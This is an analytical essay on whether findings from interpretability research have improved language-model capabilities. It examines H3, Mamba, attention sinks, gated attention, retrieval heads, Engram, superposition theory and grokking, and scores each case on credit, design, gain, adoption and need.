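Mamba's 2.8-billion-parameter language model reached a perplexity of 6.22 on the Pile. Pythia, a family of open transformers with the same data and amount of training, reached 6.73 at that size and 6.51 at 6.9 billion parameters. Gu and Dao conclude from this that Mamba matches transformers twice its size. But in their own scaling tests, which stopped at about 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba only matched a transformer with an up-to-date recipe. Mamba's clear advantage is that it generates text about five times as fast as a transformer.

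### Building the heads in by hand

H3 and Mamba let a network learn induction. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, went further and built induction heads into the network. They first tested models on a harder problem than copying. Each test used a randomly generated artificial language, defined by a machine with a small number of states. The model was given several strings from the language and had to produce more. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional networks, even those that had matched them on simpler tasks.

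The researchers then looked for the reason inside the transformers and found "n-gram heads", which match several tokens where an ordinary induction head matches one. After "New York", an n-gram head looks for earlier occurrences of "New York" and ignores a "York" that followed "Duke of". The models' predictions closely resembled those of a simple program that counts what followed each short sequence earlier in the prompt and blends the counts for longer and shorter matches. The n-gram heads fit the causal-scrubbing result, in which heads also matched more than one token.

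Akyürek and colleagues then hard-wired n-gram heads into transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks. On ordinary text, perplexity fell by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7%, in models of 340 million parameters. Of the work in this line, theirs most closely matches the worry that interpretability research improves capabilities, because the researchers identified a mechanism inside a model, built it into other models and measured an improvement on real language. The benefit could shrink towards nothing in a model a thousand times larger, which has room to learn many n-gram heads without help.

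### Did the gains last?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 LessWrong post, presented H3 as the first real example of interpretability research contributing to AI capabilities, a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author did not expect H3 or Hyena to speed up AI much and thought this kind of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but still took the case as a reason to be more careful about publishing interpretability research.

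The interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to leading models or persisted with scale. Chan cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computation usually beat structure that people build in by hand. When another reader asked for exceptions besides attention, the obvious one, Chan listed residual connections, better ways of encoding position, and layer normalisation, which keeps a network's activity in a stable range. Another participant argued that Anthropic's research had turned up mostly capabilities findings because it explored transformers in general, and recommended studying models' values instead. A third answered that narrowly targeted work would miss problems nobody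 had thought to look for.

Reading the Mamba paper shifted Chan's view. In 2024 Chan called this line of work the best argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities, and said the earlier claim that such advances were very unlikely to improve frontier models now felt much weaker. Chan still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had long studied networks on toy tasks and because Gu and Dao did not use the specific measurements from the induction heads paper.

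Since then, several developers have released widely used hybrid models with public weights. AI21 Labs released Jamba in March 2024 with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 (October 2025) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) combine a few attention layers with many layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) replaced three of every four attention layers with a form of linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and, like Mamba, carries a fixed-size summary. Alibaba kept this mixture in its Qwen3.5 models (February 2026), and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October 2025) has the same three-to-one ratio.

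These developers mainly want to save memory and time on long texts. During generation, a transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every attention layer. Replacing three quarters of those layers cuts this memory use by about three quarters once the text is long. Moonshot reported a memory saving of up to 75%, with accuracy at least as good as full attention in models of equal size. But the Chinese developer MiniMax, which used mostly linear attention in its M1 model in June 2025, returned to full attention for M2 four months later, after finding that its hybrids did worse on multi-step reasoning.

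The blanket objection of 2023 no longer holds, because hybrids have been scaled to tens and even hundreds of billions of parameters. But these hybrids still rely on a few attention layers for precise recall, and the attention-free models that were meant to replace transformers have not done so. The H3 table already suggested this in 2022, when two attention layers made nearly all the difference.

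These developers say little about interpretability when they explain their choice of layers that need less compute. Moonshot's and Alibaba's layers descend from linear attention and from older research on networks whose weights change as they process input. The gating that Alibaba adds to its remaining attention layers is more closely linked to research on models' internals. The testing method has lasted, however. Moonshot's researchers, for example, tested their new layer on a version of associative recall with several keys to look up, which descends from the task that Fu and colleagues used.

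### Applying the five tests

Credit is easy to establish for the early designs. Fu and colleagues, Poli and colleagues, and Gu and Dao all cite the Anthropic papers as a source of their tasks. The LessWrong post also quotes the Hyena team's thanks for "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". Potts, an outside observer, lists H3 and the later BASED, which combines linear attention with attention over a short window, as cases where the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models. Any credit for the production hybrids is indirect at best.

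Whether interpretability shaped an architecture's design is a stricter test, and H3 and the n-gram heads pass it most clearly. H3 has its delay-and-multiply structure because the induction tasks exposed a specific failure, and Akyürek and colleagues built n-gram heads by copying a mechanism they had found. Mamba is a weaker case because selective copying, the task that best isolates its key idea, came from earlier work on recurrent networks, and Gu and Dao connect Mamba's step size to the gates that such networks had used for decades.

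The gain is real but smaller than the headline results suggest. With equal training, the H3 hybrid beat a transformer by one point of perplexity, but a hybrid built from layers that fail the induction task beat the same transformer by 0.8 points. So at most a fifth of H3's advantage comes from the feature that interpretability inspired. Mamba's advantage in quality disappears against a well-tuned transformer, so its remaining advantage is speed. The n-gram heads gave the clearest improvement on real text, but in models far smaller than those people use.

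Between 2023 and 2026, major open-weight model families adopted Mamba-style and linear layers, but not n-gram heads or H3 itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether their strongest closed models also use hybrid architectures.

The claim for interpretability is weakest on **need**. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a paper from 2016, six years before the work on induction heads at scale. State space models for long sequences and linear attention both date from 2020 or soon after, and other groups were already adapting them to language. Gated State Spaces, built for language modelling, came out before H3, and RWKV and RetNet reached similar goals through linear attention in 2023. Someone would very probably have noticed anyway that these models recall poorly, since they fail at it so visibly on real text. The work on induction heads gave engineers a reason to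 believe that a toy task measured something important, and probably brought the diagnosis forward by months. It is hard to argue that it saved years, because the people who built H3 and Mamba were working on state space models before Anthropic published anything about induction.

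## Attention sinks, retrieval heads and stored facts: findings used to cut costs

H3, Hyena and Mamba replace attention with more efficient operations. Other researchers studied what the parts of a trained transformer do and used the findings to make transformers more efficient to run.

Much of the cost of running a transformer on long texts comes from the key-value cache, the memory that holds earlier tokens' keys and values. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the long-range part of this cache takes 890 bytes per token in that model, 437 times less than in the company's first language model. For a 100,000-token document, that reduces the long-range cache from about 39 gigabytes to 89 megabytes. When it announced the model, DeepSeek (2026) noted that charges for reading the cache often make up a large share of what AI agents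 cost to run.

### Why heads attend to the first token

The obvious way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this on Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, keeping the last 1,024 tokens as the model worked through a 65,000-token book. Its perplexity reached 5,158, so its predictions were useless, even for ordinary sentences that one would expect it to predict well without the earlier chapters. When the researchers kept the book's first four tokens together with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

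The team, from MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia, looked for the cause in the attention patterns. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, heads in every layer above the second put much of their attention on the first token, whatever the text. The researchers called such tokens attention sinks. To test whether the opening tokens matter because of their meaning or only their position, the team replaced the first four with line breaks. Perplexity stayed low, at 5.60, which suggests that position matters rather than meaning.

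The cause is the softmax, which makes each head's attention shares add up to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Xiao and colleagues argue that training leads heads to put this spare attention on the first tokens because nearly every later position can attend to them. If the first token takes a share s of a head's attention, deleting it multiplies every other share by 1/(1 − s). In one layer of a model that Alibaba's Qwen team studied later, s averaged 83%. Deleting the first token there would make the other shares almost six times as large, and heads that had been contributing very little would add a lot of irrelevant material to the residual stream.

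### StreamingLLM

The team's remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens, along with a moving window of recent ones. It also renumbers positions so that the model treats the cached tokens as one continuous short text. Without further training, Xiao and colleagues used it to run Llama-2, Falcon, MPT and Pythia models on up to 4 million tokens with stable perplexity.

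This helps some models much more than others. With a window of 4,096 tokens, it lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 3,360 to 9.6. Falcon-7B's perplexity, with a window of 2,048 tokens, fell only from 17.9 to 12.1, so that model had relied much less on its first tokens.

StreamingLLM runs up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the whole window for each new token, the only other approach that preserved quality. A plain moving window would be about as fast, but its predictions become much worse. The finding about sinks therefore made a fast method usable, much as the induction tasks did for state space models.

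The method does not increase how much text a model can use. If a user mentions a peanut allergy at the start of a day-long chat, the model cannot use that information in the evening because the software has deleted those tokens.

Xiao and colleagues also trained small models of 160 million parameters to test whether a sink could be built in. In one model's training data, every text began with the same placeholder token. With that token in the cache, the model's perplexity was 18.01, while an ordinary model needed several opening tokens to do as well. Without it, the specially trained model's perplexity rose to 1,235.

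Before Xiao and colleagues described the pattern, researchers who compress models by storing their numbers at lower precision had already found similar outliers. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2023 proposal by Miller to add 1 to the softmax's denominator, which lets a head's attention shares add up to less than one.

### Qwen's gated attention

StreamingLLM works around attention sinks. A change to the attention layer by Alibaba's Qwen team almost removes them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each head by a gate:

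Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W_g)

Here Y is the head's output, X is the vector at the current position as it enters the layer, and W_g is a learned matrix. The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and a gate near 0 shuts off the head's output at that position, so a head with nothing to contribute no longer has to send its attention to the first token.

The researchers tested the gate in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The gate added 201 million parameters and cut perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding the same number of parameters as extra attention heads gave 5.95, and adding 400 million as extra experts gave 5.96. A version with one gate value per head, which added only 1.6 million parameters, reached 5.79. The main version also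 raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 58.8% to 60.8%, and slowed the model by less than 2%.

The gain was smaller in a dense model (one without experts) of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. With total size held equal, perplexity fell from 6.18 to 6.13 and MMLU rose from 59.1% to 59.6%. But the gate also nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the training loss, and it let the team use weight updates large enough that an ordinary model failed to train.

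It is tempting to conclude that removing the sinks made the models better. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* contains the data to test that idea, because the team also tried gates that left the sinks mostly in place:

| Variant (15-billion-parameter model) | Attention on first token (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| Gate on head outputs that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1 | 5.90 | 60.1 |
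| Gate on the values, before attention combines them | 29.7 | 5.82 | 59.2 |
| Gate on head outputs | 4.8 | 5.76 | 60.8 |

A gate that cannot fall below 0.5 can't shut a head off, and it left the attention sinks almost unchanged, but it still gave nearly half of the full improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the improvement to non-linearity. Without a gate, a head multiplies its inputs by two successive matrices, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix of limited capacity. A gate between the two lets the layer compute functions that no single matrix can.

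Removing the sinks may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended their models from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 with a standard technique that rescales how the model encodes position. Before the extension, the ordinary model scored 79.5% at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a set of long-text tests, and the gated model scored 79.8%. After it, at 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 31.7% and the gated model 58.8%. The researchers suggest that rescaling disturbs the attention patterns that sinks depend on, but say they have no rigorous theory of this.

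Alibaba soon put the gate into its released models. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek, who?* covers its use in Qwen3-Next, the first Qwen release to combine gated attention with a form of linear attention. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), from the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, reports that Alibaba kept this combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The cloud company Vultr lists Qwen3.8 at 2.4 trillion parameters, so the gate is now used in a model far larger than those in the original experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, argues that the gate matters more in a hybrid such as Qwen3.5, because the model has so few full-attention layers that it loses more when they waste capacity on the first token.

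### Heads that look things up

Attention sinks are tokens that receive an attention head's surplus attention. Retrieval heads are heads that find a particular fact in a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, traces this ability to a small share of a model's heads.

The usual test hides a sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asks a question that only the needle answers. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains how researchers use this test to score each head. Each time the model writes a token of its answer, they check which earlier token the head attends to most. If that token is in the needle and matches the one the model writes, the head has retrieved it. The head's score is the share of the needle it retrieves across many tests. For example, if the needle is "the spare key is under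 the blue pot", which has eight tokens, a head that retrieves six of them retrieves three quarters of the needle.

Induction heads also copy from earlier text, but they copy whatever followed the current token last time, while what a retrieval head copies depends on the question. Wu and colleagues found that models derived from the same base model use the same retrieval heads, even after further training to handle longer texts or chat. An engineer could therefore identify the heads once and reuse the result across a family of models.

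The finding also explains a weakness of StreamingLLM. Its cache keeps only the first and latest tokens, so it deletes passages that retrieval heads would have copied from. The model still writes fluently, since most heads don't need those passages, but it gets the facts wrong. Wu and colleagues recommended taking retrieval heads into account when compressing the cache.

### A separate cache for each kind of head

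*DuoAttention* (2024) put this recommendation into practice by dividing heads into two groups. Retrieval heads keep keys and values for the entire text. All other heads, called streaming heads, keep them only for the sinks and the most recent tokens, as in StreamingLLM.

To sort the heads, the team gave each one a trainable number α that blends two versions of its output:

output = α · (output with the full cache) + (1 − α) · (output with the short cache)

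They then adjusted all the α values on artificial data designed to reveal which heads need the full text. Heads with α above a threshold became retrieval heads and the rest became streaming heads. Raising the threshold saves more memory but may turn a head that the model needs for recall into a streaming head.

The memory saving depends mostly on how many heads keep the full cache. If a fraction r of heads keep all n tokens and the others keep w tokens, the cache shrinks to a fraction r + (1 − r)·w/n of its original size. For example, if a quarter of the heads are retrieval heads that keep all 100,000 tokens of a text and the others keep 1,024, the cache shrinks to about 26% of its full size. It stays above 25% however long the text is, because the retrieval heads still store every token. DuoAttention also speeds up reading the prompt and generating the answer, and engineers can combine it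 with other ways of shrinking the cache, such as storing its numbers at lower precision.

DeepSeek reached a similar division of labour without needing to know which heads retrieve facts, because its engineers built the search into the model before training it. Nearly every layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines attention over the latest 128 tokens with a search that selects 512 entries from a compressed record of the whole text. Only four of the 40 layers compute such a record. The first two layers attend only to recent tokens, and the rest reuse one of the four records. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* traces this sharing to earlier work on efficient attention. The model's long-range cache needs about a quarter of the fast memory that its predecessor's did.

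### Where a transformer keeps its facts

A model can also answer questions about facts that are not in its prompt, such as the capital of Texas. In a widely held account from Geva and colleagues (2021), feed-forward layers work as a memory. A neuron's input weights act as a key that detects a pattern, such as a name, and its output weights act as a value that adds information about that name to the residual stream. Dai and colleagues (2022) identified "knowledge neurons" responsible for particular facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced factual recall to specific feed-forward layers and used this to edit single facts without retraining the model.

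Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek and Peking University, draws on this field. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses the work on feed-forward memory as related research, but it justifies the design with a different observation, that transformers spend several layers working out what a familiar name refers to.

Cheng and colleagues take their main example from *Patchscopes* (2024), in which Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a language model to put the contents of its own internal vectors into words. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model described the vector as a country in the United Kingdom after the first two layers, a royal title by layer 4, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife by layer 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues of the depths at which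 models acquire different concepts. They argue that using layers to work out the meaning of a fixed phrase is inefficient, because a table could supply it and leave the layers free for harder problems.

### DeepSeek's lookup memory

Engram supplies such a table. At each position, the software converts the last two tokens and the last three tokens into row numbers, using eight fixed formulas, called hashes, for each length. Two phrases that share a row under one formula will usually have different rows under the others. The software then reads the learned vectors in those rows and joins them into a single vector.

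The table has no information about context, and the same words can mean different things in different texts. So Engram compares the vector with the model's current state and computes a gate between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the vector to add to the residual stream. In the trained model, the gate opened at the ends of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way".

The lookup takes the same time however large the table is. Because the rows depend only on the input tokens, the software can fetch them from cheap ordinary memory before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues attached a 100-billion-parameter table to an 8-billion-parameter model, which slowed text generation by only 2.8%.

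The main experiment compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 72 specialised experts in each layer. For the other, the team removed 17 of those experts per layer and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for Engram tables. They also trained a larger version with 18.5 billion parameters in its tables.

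| Test | Experts only | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU (%) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning (%) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (%) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
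| PopQA, factual questions (%) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the results show 3.0. Compared with an ordinary model of the same size, the Engram model gained more on reasoning than on the two sets of factual questions, which is surprising for a memory module. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table does work that the early layers would otherwise do, leaving more layers for reasoning. When they compared the two models' internal vectors, those at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary one.

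The model keeps much of its factual knowledge in the Engram table. When the researchers switched Engram off in the trained model, scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their former level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. These drops overstate how much a model needs Engram, since a model trained without the table stores its facts elsewhere.

DeepSeek did not use Engram immediately. memU's *DeepSeek V4 Engram Memory* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, notes that the documentation for DeepSeek-V4, released in April, doesn't mention it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others. Engram's share is about 26% of the total, close to the 20% to 25% of spare parameters that worked best in the original experiments. DeepSeek now also sends requests for its older, larger V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash.

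Before its final training stages, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro on many tests with about half as many parameters. It is unclear how much Engram contributed, because DeepSeek changed the attention layers and the training method at the same time and gives much of the credit to better data. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, V4.1-Flash scored 42.3%, compared with 30.1% for the smaller V4-Flash and 55.2% for V4-Pro. Engram's lookup table evidently doesn't make up for everything a much larger model can remember.

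### Reverse engineering or ordinary debugging?

Engineers have long measured what happens inside their networks. When Alibaba's researchers added gates to the connections between layers, they monitored the size of the gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights during training) and the largest values in the residual stream. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports a lower loss and steadier training. Those measurements show an improvement but don't explain what any component computes, so they are ordinary debugging.

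The attention-sink work fits the narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability only loosely. Xiao and colleagues started from a bug, a cache that ruined predictions, but they then inspected individual parts of the network, proposed two explanations and ruled one out by changing the input. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering in similar terms. However, the result concerns a side effect of the softmax and reveals little about what a model has learned or how it reasons.

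The work on retrieval heads fits the definition of mechanistic interpretability well, because it identified specific components and what they do, and Wu and colleagues present the discovery as an advance for the field. DuoAttention fits less well, since its training procedure sorts the heads without examining what each one does. The evidence behind Engram fits to varying degrees. *Patchscopes* reads out what a vector represents at each layer but doesn't reverse engineer the circuit that produces it, while Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall tests causal effects directly.

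Anthropic did little of this groundwork. Xiao and colleagues trace the idea of sinks to research on compressing models. Qiu and colleagues cite Anthropic's induction heads paper once, in a group of four works, for the general point that different heads do different things. Cheng and colleagues cite no Anthropic research when they explain the motivation for Engram. The closest connection is that retrieval heads resemble the copying heads Anthropic's researchers had described two years earlier.

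StreamingLLM, DuoAttention, gated attention and Engram all came from people trying to make models cheaper or better, so most of these gains are not spillovers from safety research. They are evidence that looking inside a model can help with that, but not that Anthropic's safety work has done so.

### How the methods fare on the five tests

The table summarises how well each method supports the claim that an interpretability finding improved capabilities.

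| Method | Credit | Design | Gain | Adoption in leading models | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Strong | Strong | Large, in speed | Not established | Moderate |
| Gated attention | Partial | Weak | Clear at equal size | Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.8 | Weak |
| DuoAttention | Strong | Strong | Less memory, faster | Not established | Moderate |
| Engram | Strong | Moderate | Clear at equal size | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Weak |

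Interpretability had less influence on the design of the methods that leading developers have clearly adopted. Gated attention is the clearest example. Qiu and colleagues found the gate by testing designs, although *What Broke & Why* presents it as a fix for attention sinks. They had noticed that another team's attention design still performed well after they removed the component that was supposed to explain its success, leaving only a gate. They then trained and compared more than 30 variants, and their analysis of sinks helped explain why the best one worked. The closest earlier design, a 2023 method called Quantizable Transformers, did use gates to let attention heads do nothing, but its purpose was to make models easier to compress.

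Engram rates higher on design because the *Patchscopes* result suggests where to put its lookup table. If a model uses its first six layers to resolve the name "Diana", the lookup has to come early to save computation. Cheng and colleagues tried a single table at each layer of a 12-layer model, and layer 2 gave the lowest loss. They would probably have found the same placement without *Patchscopes*, since they tried every layer.

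The weakest part of the case for Engram, as for H3 and Mamba, is whether it needed the interpretability research. Language modellers counted short word sequences for decades before neural networks took over, and the text-classification tool FastText was already using learned vectors for such sequences in 2017. Several teams added similar tables to language models between 2022 and 2025 for reasons unrelated to *Patchscopes*. Cheng and colleagues list these projects, and claim as their contribution a fairer comparison and a design that works well with mixture-of-experts models and cheap memory. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which according to Vultr has 51 billion parameters in a table of this general kind.

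There is a stronger case that StreamingLLM needed interpretability research. Researchers using trial and error would be unlikely to think of keeping four meaningless tokens from the start of a book, and attention plots made the idea obvious. But models failed so dramatically without those tokens, and so many people wanted a smaller cache, that someone would probably have found the cause within a year or so. Compression researchers had already seen the same outliers and were close to an explanation. DuoAttention also relied on interpretability findings, because its short cache depends on sinks and its long cache on the discovery that only some heads retrieve facts. However, DeepSeek's much larger savings came from designing a compact cache into the model and training it that way.

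## Superposition and training dynamics: does the theory help train better models?

Findings about attention sinks and retrieval heads concern particular parts of a transformer. Interpretability researchers have also built general theories of how networks store features and learn rules. Such a theory could matter more than a finding about any single component, because engineers could apply it to every model they train.

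### Five features in two dimensions

The theory of storage starts from superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on invented data at Anthropic to see when it occurs. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

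h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features. In the training data, each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

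With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on S, the probability that a feature was zero. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

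An example with two features and one dimension shows why it matters how rarely features are active. Let W = [1, −1] and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, with x = (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8 and Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8). ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so the network reconstructs the input exactly. If both are active, with x = (0.8, 0.5), then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), so both values are wrong. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, both are active in only 1% of inputs. A network that used its one dimension only for the first feature would fail to reconstruct the second in 10% of inputs.

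Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between two forces. For a version of the network without ReLU, the loss behaves like this, where I_i is the importance of feature i:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the errors that features cause in each other when their directions overlap. Without ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. ReLU can make this beneficial because it removes negative interference, and a negative b lets it remove small positive interference too. Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", but they warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

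### From interference to scaling laws

Interference shrinks as a network gets wider. For two random vectors of length one in m dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first points along the first axis. Their overlap is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference, for example from an average squared overlap of 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions to 0.0005 in 2,000.

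*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used this fact to explain scaling laws, the regular way a language model's loss falls as the model gets larger. Developers rely on these laws to plan training runs, but researchers disagree about why the laws hold.

The three MIT physicists took Anthropic's toy model and made some features common and others rare. They controlled superposition with weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With strong decay, the network kept only the common features. Its loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred, so how fast loss fell with width depended on the data. With negative decay, which pushes each feature's vector towards length one, the network stored every feature, and its loss fell in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of data.

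Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and studied the output matrix, which has one row per token. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses to the formula

L = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the loss that extra width cannot remove, such as the unpredictability of text itself. The fit gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. From the published Chinchilla results they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

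This is a good match for a simple model, but other theories can produce similar exponents. Liu and colleagues cite one in which loss falls as 1/m because many parameters do the same job and their errors average out, though it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The toy model has no transformer layers, so it leaves out text parsing. Liu and colleagues expect parsing to matter more above about 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers rather than width.

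This result barely depends on whether superposition explains why single neurons respond to several unrelated features. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions cannot give each token its own dimension, however its neurons behave.

### Has anyone followed the advice?

In the toy model, networks with more superposition had a lower loss at the same width. Liu and colleagues propose that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, and they suspect that weight decay discourages superposition. They point to nGPT, an Nvidia architecture that keeps a model's internal vectors and the rows of its weight matrices at length one. nGPT trains faster and performs better than an ordinary transformer, and they interpret it as related to their negative weight decay.

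nGPT existed before Liu and colleagues' paper, so its success cannot show that the theory helps people design models. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model, and nobody seems to have published one that followed their advice and outperformed an ordinary model that used the same amount of compute.

Their own results also give reasons to expect little improvement. They found that real language models are already in strong superposition by default, so there may be little left to gain by adding more. The theory also offers no easy way to make loss fall faster with width. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, the toy model's exponent is roughly the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1). Loss therefore falls faster than 1/m only when a is above 1.5, and for tokens in ordinary text a is about 1. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works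 so reliably* draws the same conclusion for natural language, but suggests that faster scaling may be possible in specialised subjects where a few concepts dominate.

An engineer could still try to lower the constant C, but the theory has not yet supplied a tested method. The theory also implies that widening a model is an inefficient way to improve it. In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grew as about m^2.5, where m is the width, so doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters. Developers could already see this inefficiency from measured scaling laws, without knowing its cause.

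Some of the same researchers have extended the theory from model size to training time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a small network to copy a fixed "teacher" with 1,024 features. Without superposition, the loss after t steps fell as t^(−α), with

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

where a describes how quickly features become rarer and b how quickly they become less important. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is 0.09, so training ten times as long cuts the loss by about a fifth. With superposition, α was about 1 for all the data they tried, and ten times as much training cuts the loss by about 90%.

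That is the source of the paper's "up to tenfold acceleration". But the formula gives α = 1 when a = 2 and b = 0.5, so superposition brings no speed-up for such data. The acceleration also applies only to the middle of training, after which the network's limited width stops further progress. Language models already use superposition, so they presumably already have whatever benefit it brings. *Emergent phases of superposition* (September 2026) still uses Anthropic's toy model, in a version that gives every feature equal importance.

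### Grokking: a network that learns late

Other researchers have reverse engineered how networks learn. They often study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer when it groks addition modulo 113.

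Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus five hours is 2 o'clock, except that here the clock has 113 hours. The researchers trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

They found that the finished network really does use something like a clock. It converts each number a into an angle, w·a, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the angles of a and b with the school identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, and scores each candidate answer c by

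cos(w(a + b − c))

For each frequency k, the score for a candidate answer c is greatest when c is the correct sum. Some wrong answers score almost as high at a single frequency, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the correct answer scores highest on all five. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies.

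Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies left in, and again with those five removed. Both measures changed smoothly well before the network's accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the examples, then built the clock circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally weight decay removed those answers. Accuracy jumped only in that last phase, after the network had learned the general method.

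The finding might help people train models if it showed them how to make general circuits form sooner. In an online discussion, one commenter suggested that others might build on it to speed up learning. Nanda replied that this was the interpretability work that worried him least, because it was specific to toy models and far from the frontier. He expected any capability gains to come indirectly, for example through a better general science of deep learning.

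The measures are hard to use in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier stages of training. An engineer who wants to know whether a large model is about to learn something doesn't yet have that circuit. The same survey describes a more general account by Varma and colleagues (2023), in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. That account correctly predicted new behaviour, including "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising. These predictions are good evidence that researchers understand grokking, but they did not make any model better.

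### Attempts to speed up grokking

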